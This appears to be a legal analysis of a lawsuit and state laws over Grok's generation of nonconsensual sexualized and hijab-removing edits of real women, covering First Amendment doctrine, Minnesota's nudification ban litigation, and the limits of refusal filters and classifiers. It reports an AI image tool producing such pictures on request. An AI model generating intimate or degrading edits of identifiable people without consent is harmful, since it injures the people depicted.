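1. Delete every sexually explicit image of her in their control, and stop disclosing such images.
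2. Maintain prompt filters and output classifiers.
3. Refuse prompts that ask Grok to remove clothing from an identifiable real person.
4. Remove reported material within 72 hours of written notice.
5. Certify to the court that they are complying.

None of these terms, as reported, mentions headscarves. A hijab is clothing in the ordinary sense, so the refusal in the third term could cover a prompt to take one off. But xAI could argue that "remove clothing" means "undress", and ChatGPT made a similar distinction in the Guardian's tests. A user who asked for "long wavy hair" would arguably not be asking Grok to remove anything. The duty to delete images probably doesn't cover a picture in which only the scarf is missing, because few judges would call that sexually explicit.

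Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, since a company that disobeys can be held in contempt. If Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers want the order to protect headscarves, they should ask the judge to name headscarves in it. They may also need to narrow the word "clothing", which, read literally, includes winter coats.

The 72-hour deadline is a day longer than the one in the Take It Down Act, but it may apply to more pictures. If "reported material" includes bikini edits, X would have to remove pictures that the federal law lets it leave up.

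The refusal would protect everyone, not just Al-Khatahtbeh. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably cannot issue orders broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. That case was about government policy, but the companies would surely cite it. Jess Asato, in London, asks only that Grok stop generating images of her. A California judge could narrow Al-Khatahtbeh's order in the same way.

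Her best reply is that a general refusal would be simpler and less intrusive than one limited to her. Grok would have to compare every face with hers to recognize her in photographs that strangers upload. The Court in *CASA* accepted that an order may incidentally benefit other people, and gave the example of a neighbor whose lawsuit over loud music brings quiet to the whole street.

### The free speech objection

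The First Amendment restricts the government, and xAI is being sued by a private person. But a court that makes someone pay for speech is using government power, so the Supreme Court has applied the amendment to private lawsuits since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a libel case. The strongest argument for the companies goes roughly as follows:

1. Pictures are speech, including pictures that people make with software.
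2. Calling Grok a defective product doesn't change this, because the alleged harm comes from what its pictures show.
3. The Constitution presumptively forbids the government to punish pictures for what they show.
4. A company that is liable for what millions of strangers request will block anything close to the line.
5. So liability would suppress satire, parody and harmless edits of real people along with the unlawful pictures.

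The first premise is probably right. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games, as it does books and films. Judges have been more hesitant about AI. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights. Even if Grok's output is not itself speech, a person who asks for a cartoon of the president has something to express.

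The second premise is also largely right. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the preacher Jerry Falwell had won damages for emotional distress over a parody advertisement that portrayed him describing sex with his mother. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by such a publication without showing that it contained a false statement of fact, which the publisher either knew was false or published with reckless disregard for whether it was true.

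Hustler v. Falwell could seriously damage Al-Khatahtbeh's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She is an author and a former candidate for Congress, so a court may well treat her as a public figure, and anyone who saw the edits under her selfie could tell they were fake. She can answer that the Court was protecting debate about public figures, and that a fake picture of her in lingerie adds nothing to that debate. She can also argue that nobody took the Falwell parody for fact, whereas a realistic picture can fool people once it is shared outside the original thread.

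### How a court tests a rule about content

The third premise is true as a presumption, which the government can overcome. A rule based on the content of speech generally has to pass strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling interest, and the rule must be narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive rule would work as well. A rule that applies regardless of content, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night, faces intermediate scrutiny. It must serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

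Some categories of speech, including obscenity, defamation and child sexual abuse material, get little or no protection. Most of the bikini and lingerie pictures would not be legally obscene. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Supreme Court refused to create new unprotected categories by weighing the value of speech against its harm. Nonconsensual images therefore don't lose protection just because they do more harm than good.

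State supreme courts have nevertheless upheld laws against sharing sexual images of people without their consent. The courts in Vermont, Minnesota and Indiana applied strict scrutiny, and the Illinois court applied intermediate scrutiny. In the Minnesota case, *State v. Casillas* (2020), a man used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a sexual video of her and threatened to release it. The video later appeared online. The court found that the state had a compelling interest in protecting people from this kind of exposure. It considered the law narrow enough because, among other things, the law covered only sexual images that it defined, required intentional sharing, and applied only if the defendant knew or should have known that the person did not consent.

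Section 1708.86 has similar limits, plus exceptions for newsworthy material and protected commentary, so it looks fairly strong. The main difference is that *Casillas* was about a real video. California can't rely as heavily on privacy when software has made up the body, so it would have to stress the loss of dignity and the false impression a realistic picture creates. Those arguments may be enough. A guest on MPR News said a law on AI-generated intimate images is probably much easier to defend than California's law on election deepfakes, which covered political speech and which a court largely blocked.

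The fourth premise, about overblocking, has good support in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers liable for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, reasoning that booksellers would sell only books they had inspected and the public would lose access to uninspected books that were lawful.

This is a problem for Al-Khatahtbeh's product claims, whose main advantage is that she does not have to prove carelessness or knowledge. But xAI differs from the bookseller, who could not read every book in his shop. Grok makes the pictures itself, and xAI can run a classifier on every one. Her claim under section 1708.86 is safer because she has to prove that the companies at least should have known about the lack of consent.

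An injunction raises a further difficulty because American courts are especially reluctant to forbid speech in advance. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down newspapers as a public nuisance. But California judges may forbid someone to repeat a statement that a court has already found defamatory (*Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen*, 2007). By analogy, an order to delete particular pictures after a trial should be fairly easy to defend. An order to refuse future prompts is harder to defend because it covers pictures that no judge has seen, some of which would be lawful.

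### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The closest test of these arguments is *X.AI v. Ellison*, xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law that bars companies from giving people access to nudification tools. The legislature passed the law with one dissenting vote, Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. Companies that break it face civil penalties of up to $500,000 and lawsuits from victims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

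The lawmakers had heard from three women the same man had targeted. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, testified that he was a friend of more than 20 years who had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. He had made pornographic pictures of her and more than 80 other women. This helps explain why the law is aimed at the tool, because a ban on publishing would not stop someone who makes such pictures at home.

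Under the law, software "nudifies" a picture of an identifiable person if the result shows an "intimate part" that the original did not, and is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault law, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

That list is much broader than California's. An ordinary bikini shows the inner thighs, so the law would probably cover the edits that put Al-Khatahtbeh in bikinis, and many of the lingerie pictures too. It would not cover an edit that removed only her hijab or added only a slur. But a rule about headscarves would also need to compare the new picture with the original, as this law does.

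xAI called the law "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech" when it sued on July 27. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered in August with two preliminary arguments. One is that Grok's image generator is a tool and that providing a tool is not speech. The brief compares it to a lock pick, following an earlier court decision about software for breaking copyright locks. The comparison is weak, because the state objects to Grok's feature only because of the pictures it produces, whereas nobody objects to what a lock pick expresses.

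The other argument is that xAI cannot rely on its users' rights, because it forbids them to nudify people and so has interests opposed to theirs. This argument works for users who want to digitally undress their classmates, but it is weaker for a satirist whose picture xAI would allow.

The state also argues that the law is content-neutral because its purpose is to prevent harm, not to suppress ideas. That argument seems unlikely to succeed. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law that draws distinctions by content on its face must pass strict scrutiny whatever the government's motive, and nobody can apply this law without looking at what a picture shows. The state's fallback argument is that the law passes strict scrutiny, but to show that, it has to answer five objections.

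xAI complains that the law covers body parts people routinely show in public, Fortune (2026) reported. The state replies that a competitive swimmer chooses to appear in a Speedo, while a fully clothed man whom software puts in one does not. This is the state's best argument, and it fits the hijab well. If the wrong lies in exposing what a person chose not to show, hair can qualify as easily as a thigh, although the legislature didn't include hair in the law's list of body parts.

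**Satire.** The law has no exception for political or artistic value. xAI gives the example of a picture that turns a male politician into a shirtless strongman. The state says the realism requirement exempts parody because nobody mistakes parody for fact. But the test is whether viewers would believe the chest is his, and they might believe that even if they know the scene is a joke. The state adds that the satirist could use Photoshop, because the law exempts work that depends substantially on human skill. That exemption would help a professional cartoonist more than someone who can't draw.

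The state defends the lack of a consent exception by saying that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That doesn't help a clothing shop that wants to show a model in a swimsuit with her agreement. A consent exception is an obvious less restrictive rule, so the state would need to show that companies could not check consent reliably.

A company can be liable under the law even if it forbids nudification and enforces its rules. The state responds with xAI's figures for 2026, which include 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It argues that a company that can count such abuse knows about it. But knowing that abuse is common is different from knowing about a particular picture, and that distinction is what mattered in *Smith*. The state's better evidence is xAI's declaration that it can selectively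 switch off the relevant editing feature.

xAI argues that Minnesota could rely on its existing deepfake law and the Take It Down Act. The state answers that those laws apply only after someone has made a picture, and that more than half of victims don't know who made it. Using those laws alone, it says, would respond to the harm without stopping it at the source. This argument is persuasive in Guistolise's case but less so in Al-Khatahtbeh's, because the pictures of her appeared publicly and she knew where they came from.

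Minnesota's nudify ban serves a strong state interest but is probably too broad. The US Justice Department supports xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Critics of Musk also doubt the law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) finds that it is not narrowly tailored.

The law may survive despite its breadth. xAI is challenging the law as a whole, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court said that such a challenge succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A few problematic examples involving politicians may not meet that test when the law also covers thousands of fake nudes.

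### What the judges decided in Minnesota

Judges have ruled three times on whether Minnesota can enforce the law while the case continues. On July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it before it took effect the next day. In his two-page *Order*, Frank (2026) noted that xAI had asked for emergency help nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. He had told the two sides to try to agree to keep things as they were until a hearing, but they could not.

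On September 4, Frank again refused to block Minnesota's ban. He wrote that a company that feared irreparable harm would have acted faster, and that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* points out. xAI appealed the same day.

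On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold while it considers the appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. xAI had disputed that it delayed and said its image tool had "rigorous protections" against nudifying real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

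The court gave no reasons for its order, so it is unclear whether the judges expect xAI to win. Appeals courts normally consider the chance of success before they block a law, but these judges may have acted because they disagreed with Frank about the delay. Earlier in 2026, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, the same court upheld a refusal to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. It required proof of irreparable harm even though the case was about free speech, and it has not explained why xAI did better.

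None of the three rulings decides whether Grok's pictures are speech, whose speech they are, or which level of scrutiny applies. No ruling on the appeal itself seems to have been reported by the end of November. An Eighth Circuit ruling will not bind a judge in California, and its reasoning may not apply easily to this case. If the court objects to the lack of exceptions for consent and satire, section 1708.86 already has versions of both. Al-Khatahtbeh's proposed injunction is more vulnerable because the refusal she wants, at least as reported, has neither exception.

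### The picture that Julien Odoul posted

An order or law that protected headscarves would also have to deal with political argument about them. The hardest example so far is an altered picture that the French politician Julien Odoul posted in September 2026. It showed a Muslim woman without her hijab, which he presented as "French Freedom" (Syahirah 2026, *French Freedom*). A ban on wearing the veil in public was front-page news in France that month, according to Acrimed's *Interdiction du voile*, and commentators favored Odoul's party to win the presidential election eight months later.

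Sabrina Sebaihi, another member of the French parliament, reported the post to the judicial authorities (Idir, 2026, *Un député RN utilise l’IA pour « retirer » le voile d’une femme*). TRT Haber's *Fransa'da aşırı sağcı milletvekilinin başörtüsünü tahkir eden paylaşımına suç duyurusu* describes a criminal complaint over the post, which may be Sebaihi's.

French law offers one way to draw the line. The penal code makes it a crime to publish a montage of someone without their consent, including AI-generated content, unless it is obviously a montage or the publisher says it is one. The offense does not require nudity, so it can cover the removal of a hijab. But Odoul would have a defense if his post made clear that the picture was altered, and so would most users who edited Al-Khatahtbeh's selfie in public replies.

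In the United States, Odoul's post would be among the kinds of speech the First Amendment protects most strongly. Whether women should wear the veil is a political and religious question, and he was taking a side. A rule that banned removing hijabs but allowed adding them would look like the government taking the other side. A rule that covered both would avoid this problem but restrict more speech.

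A better reason for restricting the picture is that Odoul did not need this particular woman. As far as anyone has reported, she was a passer-by with no part in the debate. He could have made the same point almost as well with a drawing, an invented face or a model who agreed to pose. A satirist who mocks a president can't use a substitute, because the joke is about the president. So a rule could protect identifiable private people from realistic edits of their religious dress and still leave everyone free to say anything they like about veiling.

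Under this reasoning, an edit that only removes Al-Khatahtbeh's hijab might get more protection than Odoul's picture of a stranger. She has written a memoir and run a website about being a Muslim woman, and her hijab is part of her public argument, so someone criticizing that argument could say that the picture had to be of her. The result is awkward because she may feel the loss just as keenly.

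A rule limited to sexualized pictures would cover the lingerie and bikini edits. It would barely restrict political argument about veiling, since critics can dispute everything Al-Khatahtbeh has written about the hijab without showing her in underwear. It is also the kind of rule that American courts are most likely to uphold. But it would not cover Odoul's picture if the woman's new clothes were ordinary, or the removal of Al-Khatahtbeh's scarf, which her lawyers say was an injury in itself.

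### What a filter can and cannot recognize

Any of these rules would depend on software that decides within seconds whether to refuse a request. It would have to answer three questions, some harder than others.

The first is whether the picture shows an identifiable real person. A filter doesn't need the person's name for this. It can't reliably distinguish a photograph from a good AI-generated picture, but it can treat every realistic face as real. That would block some edits of people who do not exist, which seems a small loss.

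The second is whether the person agrees. Checking which account posted the photograph is only a rough test, because people post pictures of their friends. A face check would be more accurate. OpenAI's video app Sora launched in 2025 with a feature that let people record themselves and choose who could use their likeness. A similar system in Grok would let a woman try on a swimsuit, or see herself without her scarf, while blocking the same request from anyone else. But she would have to give xAI a recording of her face, which many people would reasonably refuse.

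A filter mostly can't answer the third question, whether the user is a satirist. The same picture of a shirtless politician can be a joke, an insult or propaganda, depending on who posts it and what they write beside it. A company could allow nonsexual edits of people who hold public office and label the results. This would protect most political satire, but not jokes about celebrities and business leaders, and the company would need a more or less arbitrary list of who counts as holding public office.

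Even a good filter would make many mistakes. Suppose Grok gets 500,000 image requests a day, about the number of pictures it posted daily in early January, and 2 percent ask it to undress a real person. A filter that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest would stop 9,500 bad requests and miss 500. It would also block 9,800 lawful ones, slightly more than half of everything it stopped. These figures are made up, but the pattern holds whenever bad requests are a small share of the total.

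Liability would lead to overblocking if the injunction required Grok to refuse every such prompt. The companies would break it 500 times a day, and they would probably respond with a stricter filter that blocks even more lawful pictures. If the injunction instead required them to maintain filters of a stated quality and correct mistakes quickly, they could comply without blocking everything that looks risky. Al-Khatahtbeh's second and fourth proposed terms come close to this, but the third, as reported, is absolute.

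The companies can't easily argue that any limit on editing real people would ruin Grok, because X announced in January that it had stopped the Grok account from putting real people in bikinis. That announcement made no exception for satire either. X can set such a rule for its own product, but a judge who ordered the same thing would have to justify it under the First Amendment.
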